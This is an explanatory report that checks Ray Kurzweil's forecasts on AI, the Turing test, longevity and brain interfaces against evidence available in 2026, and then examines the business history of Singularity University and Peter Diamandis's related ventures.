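*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was fairly careful about 2029. Computers would routinely pass what looked like valid Turing tests, but people would still argue about whether machines matched human intelligence in all its variety. (A Popular Mechanics article republished in Croatia, Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, gives the 1999 threshold for human-level AI as a trillion operations a second. Kurzweil's own estimate for one brain is 20,000 times higher.)

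By 2005 Kurzweil had dropped this doubt. AI Impacts quotes him as expecting computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s, which would show "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the date. In a Guardian interview that year, he defined human-level AI as matching the most skilled people in a field, and said some skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, might take a few years beyond 2029.

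Passing for an ordinary person in a chat and doing a mathematician's job are different standards, and a program may meet either one without meeting the other.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that people draw on bodily experience and emotion when they talk, and that a machine without them would be recognizable as a machine.

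The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of most experiments. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people.

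Even a machine that imitated people perfectly would meet the second condition in only 56% of trials. This figure comes from counting every possible set of rankings, since the judges would be equally likely to put the four candidates in any order.

 

Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the machine must pass. If it had to pass all three, even a perfect imitator would succeed less than 18% of the time, so the bet committee's decision on this will greatly affect the machine's chances.

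The bet is still open. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, made headlines for passing a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on the site Metaculus have put the chance that an AI will pass in time under the bet's rules at 85%, in response to a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

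### Recent Turing tests

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence. In each of 1,023 games, a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some of the models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang. Judges chose GPT-4.5 in this role over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 36% when it had no character to play.

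Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5, playing the same character, won 59% of its games.

| Experiment | Machine | Length of game | Judges who picked the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, playing a character | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, no character | Up to 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Up to 5 minutes | 77% |
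| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, playing a character | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | 30–100 minutes | 47% (44% wrong, 8% undecided) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit; 14 minutes on average | 97% |

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), in the last row, appears to contradict the studies that found a pass. It followed Turing's original instructions as closely as possible, and 36 of 37 judges identified the machine. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the passes in other studies, but in their own data the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right. More likely explanations are the model, GPT-4-Turbo, which dates from 2023, and the prompt, which told it to answer in formal language.

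The Finnish result also counts against the time-limit explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to fail because its training data contained much less Finnish than English, but judges did no better than chance. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 rounds and were right in only two. However, the study had only 36 games. Judges also asked an average of only about five questions, and two hours of questioning would be a much harder test.

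The evidence for Kapor's argument about bodily experience is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because the training text is full of people describing them. But Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Judges with that kind of specialist knowledge would improve Kapor's chances.

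The test has also become a poor measure of intelligence. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and *not* knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. An article in Science, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), argues against judging AI by how well it imitates people. So if Kurzweil wins his bet, the win won't necessarily show what he thought in 2005 it would.

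### How far the experts have moved

For most of Kurzweil's career, specialists expected human-level AI much later than he did. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of those polled said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Later surveys asked for dates:

| Survey | What machines must do | Median date |
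|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (170 experts) | Most jobs, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 (352 researchers) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 (738 researchers) | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 (2,778 researchers) | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Beat top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |

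The median moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, but it is still far later than 2029. The 2026 figure, from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, is based on a different panel and definition, so it isn't evidence that experts have become more cautious since 2023. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116.

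Forecasts of when an AI will pass the Turing test itself have come much closer to Kurzweil's date. On a Metaculus question listed alongside Barnett's, the median forecast for when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial version of the test was 10 May 2029.

Recent experience suggests that the dates forecast in the surveys are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and expert general forecasters even less. Most bold forecasts were only somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, in which AI surpasses people within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised that figure to about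 75%.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Some people in the industry think human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Astra's scores were also uneven, at 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer.

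AGI Society also reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns that even a near-perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

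The same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify it.

Kurzweil's forecast, as he worded it in 1999, has arguably come true early, including its prediction of continuing controversy. The broader version, an AI that can do everything any person can, hasn't come true yet. But with three years left, 2029 is a reasonable forecast for it, which few specialists would have said in 1999.

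### The date and the reasons for it

Kurzweil's main plan for the software was to copy the brain, but his second option, training neural networks on text, worked instead. Companies trained large networks to predict text, then improved them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

Brain scanning is far from ready. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even if the largest complete map doubled in size every year, as Kurzweil expected of brain databases, it would not match a human brain in size until about 2043. Researchers also made the fly map from slices of a dead brain, whereas Kurzweil expected tiny robots to scan living brains.

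His hardware argument did better, but it explains only part of what happened. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year after 2010. Computing per dollar has recently grown by about 50% a year, which accounts for roughly a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Higher spending accounts for more than half, since the cost of training the most expensive models rose about 2.4-fold a year. Algorithms also improved, and another Epoch AI estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months.

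Kurzweil's threshold was the point at which $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain has. In late 2026, $1,000 buys about a fortieth of his estimate for the brain, even counting fast 4-bit operations. This hasn't held AI back, because companies spend billions of dollars on training and then share each model among millions of users.

Training offers a more interesting comparison. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At Kurzweil's figure for the brain,

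(2 × 10²⁵) / (2 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁹ seconds

or about 32 years of one brain's activity. That could be a coincidence, and GPT-4 was well below human level at many tasks. Still, it suggests that his estimate of the brain was useful for roughly when machines would become capable, even though he applied it to the wrong budget. Hardware improved more slowly than he expected and spending rose much faster, so two of his errors partly cancelled out.

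### The end of ageing

Kurzweil predicts in his 2024 book that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030, and that medicine will largely overcome ageing by the end of the 2030s. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports later dates from other optimists. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for longer lives, sees roughly a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by the middle or end of the 2030s. The geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

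The restriction to diligent people makes the forecast hard to check. Life expectancy is a statistic about populations, and nobody can measure it for one careful person. For whole populations, however, it's possible to work out what escape velocity requires. An adult's risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age, so the death rate at age x is roughly

m(x) = a × exp(0.087x)

where a depends on how good medicine is. As people get a year older, their risk rises by about 9%. Their remaining life expectancy stops shrinking only if medicine cuts the death rate at every age by about 8.3% a year. In the United States, death rates adjusted for age fell by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2019. That offset around six weeks of each year's ageing, so progress would have to become about eight times faster.

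Life expectancy hasn't been rising faster recently. American life expectancy at birth was 78.7 years in 2010 and 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about eight days a year. Drug overdoses and the pandemic held the American figure down, but Japanese women, who live longer than almost anyone, also gained less than a year over the same period.

Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied this slowdown in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), using data from 1990 to 2019 for the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very long-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had generally slowed, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100. They defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, which is less than a third of the gain needed for escape velocity.

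The main historical reply is that experts have announced limits before and been wrong. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure had risen by about a quarter of a year annually for 160 years, repeatedly passing supposed ceilings. This is a good argument against a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't help Kurzweil much, because he needs life expectancy to rise by about a full year annually.

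A stronger reply is that past trends can't account for a future treatment that slows ageing itself. Olshansky and colleagues accept this, and their conclusion applies only if no such treatment arrives. Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthens the lives of mice, but no drug has yet been shown to extend human life by slowing ageing. In January 2026 American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to test partial reprogramming in people with damaged optic nerves. The technique aims to return old cells to a younger state. Success in the eye would be important, but it would not show that the technique extends life.

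### Robots in the blood and links to the brain

Kurzweil expects nanorobots to patrol the bloodstream and repair the body, and in the 2030s to connect the brain to computers through its smallest blood vessels. The nearest existing devices that are small enough are very simple, such as folded pieces of DNA that have carried a clotting agent to tumours in mice. Devices that can compute are still too big. In December 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described programmable swimming robots that measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. The narrowest blood vessels are no wider than a red blood cell, which is about 8 micrometres across. The robots also run on light, which doesn't reach most of the body.

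Brain implants are further along. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant with 256 electrodes let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer with up to 97% accuracy. Neuralink's device has about 1,000 electrodes, and about twenty people had received it by early 2026. These implants restore lost abilities but don't make anyone more intelligent.

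The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown exponentially, but slowly. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) found that it had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that pace, growing from 1,000 neurons to a million, which is a tiny fraction of the brain, would take about 74 years. If the number doubled every two years instead, it would reach roughly 700,000 by 2045.

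Kurzweil may be able to say that humans have merged with AI even without brain implants. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), which lists him as an adviser to the brain-interface company Subsense, quotes him describing the building of machines that use language as "a way of us expanding who we are". If using AI counts as merging with it, the merger has already begun, but that claim is much weaker than the one he made for 2045.

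### Why AI moved faster than medicine

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast had an advantage over his nanorobot forecasts, which specify the device. He predicted only what a machine would do, so the forecast could come true by a method he hadn't expected. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because he also predicted the end of ageing as a result, and any treatment that achieved it would count.

Speed of feedback probably matters more. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests quickly, so an AI can learn from millions of scored attempts. Testing whether a treatment extends life takes much longer, because a mouse lives for two or three years and a person for about eighty. Developers can also buy more chips to train a larger model, but more funding doesn't shorten the time it takes patients to age. A company can release a chatbot that makes mistakes and correct it later, but that isn't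 acceptable for a robot in the bloodstream.

Kurzweil answers that AI will simulate the body and produce in hours the evidence that now takes years of trials. That could make the search for treatments much faster. But before researchers can trust a simulation of ageing, they have to compare its predictions with what happens to people, which is slow. A ten-year trial that began in 2026 would finish in 2036, four years after Kurzweil's date for escape velocity. Biological markers of ageing might shorten the wait, if researchers can show that improving them makes people live longer.

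## Singularity University, from summer school to company

Kurzweil and Diamandis opened Singularity University in 2009 to teach people to act on the forecasts for 2029. It began as a non-profit summer school for people who wanted to use technology against problems such as poverty and disease. It is now a for-profit company that mostly sells short courses to executives, and it has never been an accredited university.

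### A summer at NASA

Diamandis got the idea for the school while reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to *Singularity University*, Scientific American's report on the launch. Kurzweil became chancellor and announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009. It leased a campus at Ames, a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley, and Google was an early sponsor. Nokia, Autodesk and the biotechnology company Genentech also signed up in its first few years.

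The founders planned a nine-week course costing $25,000, which was later extended to ten weeks. Students lived in dormitories, heard lectures on fast-moving technologies and worked on ideas for using them. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places. This made the school more selective than Harvard, according to *More on virtual professors won't ask for tenure* (2009), a blog post quoting the Chronicle of Higher Education.

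The programme later became free to students, with Google contributing $1.5 million a year. That sum would have paid for 60 students at the original fee.

The school aimed to give students the skills for "delivering real humanitarian impact to 1 billion people", the Center for Public Integrity reported. One of four political fundraising committees linked to the organisation was called "10^9+" (10^9 is one billion).

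### Becoming a company

In 2012 the school began preparing to become a benefit corporation, a company that can pay profits to shareholders but whose directors must also consider its effect on society. Higher Ed Dive found that the founders had already registered a corporation, Singularity Education Group, while a spokesman was still saying they hadn't made a final decision. The new company took over the school's name in 2013.

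The school also tightened its rules on student projects. Higher Ed Dive reported that the school could now demand part-ownership of software students developed, and could stop alumni from turning a project into a start-up if they weren't "in good standing" or the business conflicted with its mission. Some faculty members thought the rules would keep the school close to new technology. Others thought they would stop people from sharing ideas, which was much of the reason for bringing them together.

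In 2012 the school bought Singularity Hub, a science news site, and the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI. WestRiver Group, an investment firm, became the company's lead investor in 2016. In February 2018 the company announced another $32 million from investors, including Boeing. A free summer course doesn't bring in much money. Sponsors may accept that in return for good publicity, but investors generally want the business to grow.

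### What customers pay for

The flagship product is now the Executive Program. A Wired report, *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013), describes a class of about 80 people who had paid up to $12,000 each for seven days. The next class, in May 2027, costs $15,900 for five days, according to Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program*.

| Course | Price | Length | Price per day |
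|---|---|---|---|
| Summer programme, 2009 | $25,000 | Nine weeks | $400 |
| Executive course, December 2012 | Up to $12,000 | Seven days | $1,710 |
| Executive course, 2019 | $14,500 | One week | $2,070 |
| Global Startup Program, 2019 | $30,000 | Six weeks, plus a year of online networking | $710 |
| Executive Program, May 2027 | $15,900 | Five days | $3,180 |

The daily price of the executive course has risen by 86% since 2012, well ahead of inflation. Travel and hotels are extra.

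Each class takes up to 120 people, so a full one brings in $1.9 million at the list price. The days run from 8am to 9pm. Participants start with exponential growth and why it matters, move on to individual technologies, and spend the last two days working out what to do about them. One session covers longer lives and merging minds with machines. Another is billed as a chance to "cut through the hype" about self-driving vehicles, so not all the teaching is credulous. On the last day, participants plan what they will do back at the office in a workshop called "The Monday Problem".

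This kind of income depends on full classes and satisfied customers, and not directly on accurate forecasts, because customers pay long before anyone can check the forecasts. The Daily Beast reported that Diamandis told one executive class that self-driving cars would eliminate all driving deaths within a decade and that excellent medical care would become essentially free. Forecasts like these make the week memorable, and the company keeps the fees even if they turn out to be wrong. The same is true of most business conferences, though most of them don't claim to teach people how to predict the future.

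The company has several other sources of income, and each encourages something slightly different.

**Custom programmes and consulting** bring in more money per customer. The best customers are large companies that fear disruption and can pay for advice about it. Nikola Danaylov, a blogger and podcaster on the Singularity, wrote in 2015 that the price of an event had risen from about $100,000 to between $250,000 and $500,000. In 2019 the company expanded this business by buying the consultancy Uncommon Partners (High, 2019, *Singularity University Acquires Uncommon Partners To Build Innovation Lab*). It also developed joint courses with the business school INSEAD.

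Memberships for individuals and businesses provide regular income as long as members renew, so the company has to keep offering them something new.

Conferences and country partnerships spread the brand. Local partners in countries such as Brazil and Australia run events under the Singularity name, so the company can reach new markets without staffing every event itself. The company also has an incentive to control the name tightly. Danaylov complained that volunteers in local chapters needed a licence and headquarters' approval for their speakers.

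**Stakes in start-ups** reward Singularity University for choosing businesses that grow, but they can take years to pay anything. Danaylov put the usual stake at 5%. The university would have to sell 5% of companies worth $38 million in total to earn as much as it gets from one full executive class. Later funding rounds also usually shrink an early investor's share. The university would earn nothing from a free public resource like Wikipedia, however many people used it.

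### The 2018 investigation

About a week after the company announced its new investment, Bloomberg Businessweek published *Future U Has A Dark Past* (McBride, 2018), an investigation by the journalist Sarah McBride. It drew on police files, other documents and interviews with students and staff. Two days after it appeared online, Rob Nail, the chief executive, replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018) that the article contained factual errors and that much of it concerned people who were no longer involved.

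| Subject | McBride's report | Nail's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google's funding | Google withdrew its funding in 2017 | Google reduced its funding for the summer programme because the company had decided to redesign it; Google still supported another start-up initiative |
| Staff cuts | The company dismissed 14 of about 170 staff and suspended the programme after Google withdrew | The company had decided to postpone the programme months before Google's decision, so the staff had no work |
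| Sexual assault | Allegation that a teacher assaulted a former student | No specific answer |
| Theft | An executive stole more than $15,000; reported as fact | No specific answer |
| Discrimination | A former employee's allegation of gender and disability discrimination | The company doesn't tolerate discrimination, and outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant |

The two accounts agree that the summer programme lost its Google funding and that Singularity University suspended it. Their main disagreement is about which happened first. Nail said he understood that Google might reconsider funding the programme when it relaunched. By late 2019 the relaunched programme cost $30,000 to attend, so nobody seems to have replaced the subsidy that had made it free.

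Nail's reply is weaker on the more serious accusations. He attributed many of them to a "predecessor organization", the school before it became a for-profit company, but Bloomberg later dated the alleged assault to 2013, the year the new company took over. Nail also didn't name the outside auditors or publish their findings. None of this proves the allegations of assault and discrimination, but his general denial gives readers little help in judging them.

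McBride also found people unhappy with the company's direction. Vivek Wadhwa, who had run the faculty until 2013, said it had "lost its soul" and become a "moneymaking corporation". Alumni said it was turning into just another organiser of conferences and executive seminars. Nail wrote that the company's mission and impact were still the highest priority, alongside building a sustainable organisation.

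### Job cuts and a new leadership

In November 2019 the company announced more cuts. It wouldn't say how many jobs would go, but a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg about 60. Many of the affected employees heard the news while working at a Singularity conference in Athens. Nail left after eight years as chief executive. Kurzweil and Diamandis wrote to the faculty that they were more dedicated to the company than ever.

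Steve Leonard was due to take over in May 2020, according to Asian Scientist's *SGInnovate’s Founding CEO To Lead Singularity University*. He had previously led SGInnovate, an organisation in Singapore that built and invested in technology start-ups. The COVID-19 pandemic made it a very bad time to take charge of a company that relied on international travel and in-person events. He has since left, and Erik Anderson, the chairman, became chief executive on 1 January 2023, according to Singularity University.

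Anderson is also the founder and chief executive of WestRiver, the lead investor. Aaron Vaccaro, the company's president since 2023, came from WestRiver too and, according to Whitworth University's *Aaron Vaccaro*, is still an operating partner there. Singularity University's *Our Futuremakers* lists Kurzweil as chancellor and Diamandis as executive founder. The founders still provide the company's ideas and public image, but people from its main investor manage it.

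By late 2026 the company had a fairly narrow range of products. Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* offers three ways to start: the Executive Program, custom programmes and a three-day course on biotechnology. The summer programme isn't among them. (Abundance360, Diamandis's paid membership and summit, also became part of the company.)

On the same web page, the company says its mission "has not changed" since the launch. It presents Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of change in a century as the premise, and describes this as twice the time between the birth of agriculture and the birth of the internet. But Kurzweil meant 20,000 years of change at the pace of the year 2000, and change was far slower for most of the time since farming began. The company's comparison therefore greatly understates its founder's forecast, apparently by accident.

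### Scarcity and abundance

Danaylov gives the most detailed critique of the business itself. In a talk to a local Singularity University group in the Netherlands, he summed up the organisation's business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Danaylov, 2015) argues that the organisation ignores the advice it sells.

Danaylov's main example is Singularity University's recorded lectures. He had heard from several people that the school was withholding hundreds of videos because some of the faculty feared that nobody would pay for courses if the recordings were free. Yet MIT, Stanford and Harvard had put many of their courses online without losing their students. He also pointed out that Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes free lessons, could reach far more people for the same money.

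Danaylov then tested the school against Diamandis's own description of exponential technologies. Diamandis says they become digital, grow deceptively slowly at first and disrupt existing markets, after which products lose their physical form, get much cheaper and become available to everyone. Danaylov found that the school instead gathered people in one place, charged them more each year and ran everything from headquarters. Salim Ismail, who wrote *Exponential Organizations*, had told him in an interview that Singularity University wasn't an exponential organization.

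About a day and a half after Danaylov published this, Nail phoned him. According to Danaylov, Nail said that some of the points were good and others bad, but did not say which.

Danaylov is right about the recordings, which cost almost nothing to share. Singularity University (2025) more or less conceded the point ten years later, when it started selling online courses and advertised them as "previously exclusive content". Prices start at $449, which is much less than the Executive Program costs, though Khan Academy's courses are free.

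His argument works less well for the classes. There really are a limited number of seats in a room, and many executives are probably paying to meet the other 119 people. He also exaggerated when he wrote that the school gave no help at all to people who couldn't pay. Singularity Hub's articles were free, and so was the summer programme for part of its history. His guess that the founders were preparing to sell the company, most likely to Google, hasn't come true either. (He mentions that Singularity Hub once failed to call him back about a job as a writer, and says he is glad it didn't.)

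Danaylov, who also writes as Socrates, criticised the company's new slogan, "Be Exponential", in *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential* (2018). He argued that it confused a means with an end, since the Black Death also spread exponentially. The company's earlier promise to solve humanity's grand challenges had at least given the technology a purpose.

Bloomberg reported that many alumni credit the programmes with introducing them to new ideas and helping them think more ambitiously, while others find the programmes over-hyped and the culture toxic. The company quotes a strategy executive who calls the course the best professional development he has ever done. It also says that 92% of attendees felt a positive effect on their personal or professional development and that more than 80% could apply what they learned at work.

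The company selling the course supplied these percentages without saying how many people it surveyed or comparing the results with those of other executive courses. Oddly, it also gives the same figure, 92%, for a different question, the share of alumni who recommend the course. There is no reason to doubt that plenty of people enjoyed the course and found it useful, but an executive can apply an idea at work even if the idea is wrong.

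### Matternet and Getaround

The school's start-ups are a better test of whether it helps anyone besides its students. Matternet and Getaround are two of the best known, so they probably make the whole group look better than it is.

A team at the school started Matternet in 2011 to deliver goods by drone in developing countries without good roads. Fortune (2015) reported that the company had shown it could carry medicine and medical samples to hard-to-reach places. At the time, it was turning to business customers and planned to sell its drones for $5,000 or lease them for about $1,000 a month.

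Matternet is still in business. Its M2 aircraft is certified in the United States, and the company began flying between two London hospitals in April 2026, Food On Demand (2026) reported. In May, Matternet (2026) announced that it had raised about $33 million and gone public by merging with a shell company. It has also tested deliveries for a fried-chicken chain in the United States.

Matternet is still a small business. Sacra's *Matternet Reliant on Single Customer* says all of the company's revenue in the first half of its 2026 financial year came from one customer. Matternet's chief executive, Andreas Raptopoulos, expects American drone deliveries to grow 1,000-fold in four or five years, which would require about four- to sixfold growth a year. The company aims to make a million deliveries a day by 2032, using about 40,000 aircraft.

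Matternet's original idea of using drones to deliver goods where roads are poor was a good one, but Zipline has done more with it. Zipline has a larger fleet and has delivered blood and medicine by drone in Rwanda since 2016. Matternet's recent expansion has been in the United States and Europe, where roads are mostly good.

Getaround let people rent out their cars when they weren't using them. It raised more than $750 million, according to Kowatek's *Getaround abruptly shuts down US car-sharing operations*, a repost of a news report. It joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2022 and received a delisting warning within months. The exchange moved to remove its shares in August 2024. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2024 was $22.4 million, slightly less than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Carsharing Marketplaces Getaround and HyreCar Wind Down US Operations*.

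Getaround (2025) announced in February 2025 that it would close its American business. Its European business continued until May 2026, when it combined with GoMore, a Danish competitor. *Getaround Combines European Operations with GoMore* (2026), a statement from Getaround's law firm, Orrick, says the combined company operates in 11 countries. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Danish carsharing company GoMore acquires Getaround Europe* describes the deal more plainly as a takeover.

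People in Europe can still rent a neighbour's car through a service that Getaround helped to build, but much of that service came from two companies it bought in 2019, Drivy in France and Nabobil in Norway. Most of what survived of the global business that Getaround's investors funded had therefore started without Singularity University.

### Counting to a billion

According to Danaylov, the school aimed to help a billion people within ten years. In 2015 he argued that an organisation growing exponentially towards that goal should already have reached 125 million to 250 million people, and he couldn't find any grand challenge on which the school had made a measurable difference. The ten years have since passed, whether counted from 2009 or 2015. CIC's *Steve Leonard*, a profile from his time as chief executive, repeats the goal of a billion people but gives no date.

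The start-ups don't come close to reaching a billion people. Even with a million deliveries a day, each to a different person, Matternet would need 1,000 days to get there. Getaround was far too small to make up the difference.

The company's website gives the number of alumni, experts and countries, but not the number of people helped. In 2025 the company claimed to have inspired more than 200,000 leaders. For them to help a billion people in total, each would have to help about 5,000 who wouldn't otherwise have been helped, with no overlap. Someone who runs a health ministry or a large company might be able to do that. The company could also argue that its students help others indirectly, in ways no one can fully trace. But showing that they had helped a billion people would require a record of what alumni did and an estimate of what they would have done anyway.

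## Books, summits and funds that sell the forecasts

Singularity University is one of several businesses that depend on these forecasts. Diamandis also has a newsletter, two podcasts, a paid summit, a chain of longevity clinics, a prize foundation and stakes in several venture funds. Insiders call this network the "Peterverse", according to *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, a New Yorker profile (Friend, 2025). Joe Polish, a marketer who helped launch the summit, told Friend that Diamandis had learned that "a compelling offer is ten times more powerful than a convincing argument".

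### From a free briefing to the inner circle

The free material advertises paid products. In July 2025 Abundance360, Diamandis's membership organisation, invited people to a free online briefing on longevity, promising to help them "benefit personally and financially from this exploding $38 trillion market". The briefing promoted a trip to meet longevity companies. Friend reports that people pay $70,000 each for such trips, where they meet scientists, invest in experimental treatments and secure the treatments for themselves.

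A market of $38 trillion would be bigger than the annual output of the United States. The number probably comes from a 2021 paper by Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair, which estimated how much Americans would value an extra year of life expectancy from slower ageing. That estimate reflects how much people value being alive and does not predict what they will spend on treatments.

Abundance360 sells three levels of membership. The new prices below come from its *Abundance Application*, and the old ones are from the previous year.

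| Level | Previous year | 2026–27 | Rise | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | $10,000 | $12,500 | 25% | Workshops, forums and the summit online |
| Fellow | $23,500 | $27,500 | 17% | The summit in person |
| Patron | $45,000 | $55,000 | 22% | An extra day, private lunches, front-row seats and direct access to Diamandis |

The organisation has more than 600 members, so it should take in at least $7.5 million a year at list prices. A Patron pays twice as much as a Fellow, and the extra $27,500 mostly buys time with Diamandis. Polish says "scarcity and fear of missing out" drive these events, and Danaylov makes a similar complaint about Singularity University.

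Diamandis charges $70,000 for a speech near his home in California, $100,000 on the East Coast and $250,000 abroad. Vesalius Longevity Labs (2026) announced in November that he was joining its board.

### Fountain Life

Diamandis founded the Fountain Life clinics with two doctors and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. According to Friend, membership costs $21,500 a year, plus about $5,000 for supplements and extra tests. An $85,000 programme adds a coach, a nutritionist and treatments such as replacing the plasma in a patient's blood. The clinics had 2,600 patients in 2025, so basic membership alone would bring in about $56 million a year if everyone paid full price.

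Early testing can find a treatable disease even if nobody defeats ageing, but the forecasts make the membership look far more valuable. If longevity escape velocity is close, a patient who survives until then could gain decades, so almost any price for a few extra years seems reasonable. Diamandis makes this argument himself, describing twenty more healthy years as a "bridge" to the next twenty.

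The 52 supplements Diamandis takes each day, down from 74, are harder to justify. Michael Roizen of the Cleveland Clinic told Friend that sleep, diet, exercise and other basics can make a 32-year difference to lifespan, while supplements add only four years.

Fountain Life has sometimes advertised more than its clinics provided. *Review of Peter Diamandis Fountain Life clinics*, a post on a stem-cell blog, quotes a present-tense claim on Diamandis's website that the company's therapies use "the most potent stem cells". When the blogger phoned one clinic, an employee said it sold stem-cell injections. The chief executive, William Kapp, then denied this and said the company would offer cell therapies only in approved trials.

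In December 2024 Diamandis told a meeting of doctors and scientists that his clients would get early access to a blood filter, made by ExThera Medical, that can "filter out metastatic cancer". A month later the New York Times reported that a clinic in Antigua had used the filters on people with advanced cancer, and that at least six had died after treatment. ExThera says the patients knew the treatment was experimental. Diamandis told Friend that the report had "paused a lot of Fountain Life's plans" with ExThera, but that the company had also had "some incredible breakthroughs".

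### The XPRIZE

Diamandis's non-profit XPRIZE Foundation tests forecasts more strictly than his other ventures do. He got the idea from Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris, which won a $25,000 prize that competitors had spent $400,000 pursuing. In 1996 he announced a $10 million prize for a private spaceflight, and a team funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen won it eight years later.

Each prize sets a goal, and usually a deadline, so the public can see when the prize fails. The $30 million Google Lunar XPRIZE proved too ambitious and ended in 2018 without a winner. The foundation underestimated progress in genome sequencing and cancelled that prize in 2013 because companies were already cutting costs without it.

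The current longevity prize offers up to $81 million for a treatment that makes people's muscles, brains and immune systems function as if they were twenty years younger. Teams have until 2030 and must show the effect in a one-year trial on people aged 50 to 80. Jamie Justice, who runs the competition, told Diamandis that a ten-year gain felt possible in one of the three areas but "crazy" in all three, and he responded by raising the target to twenty years.

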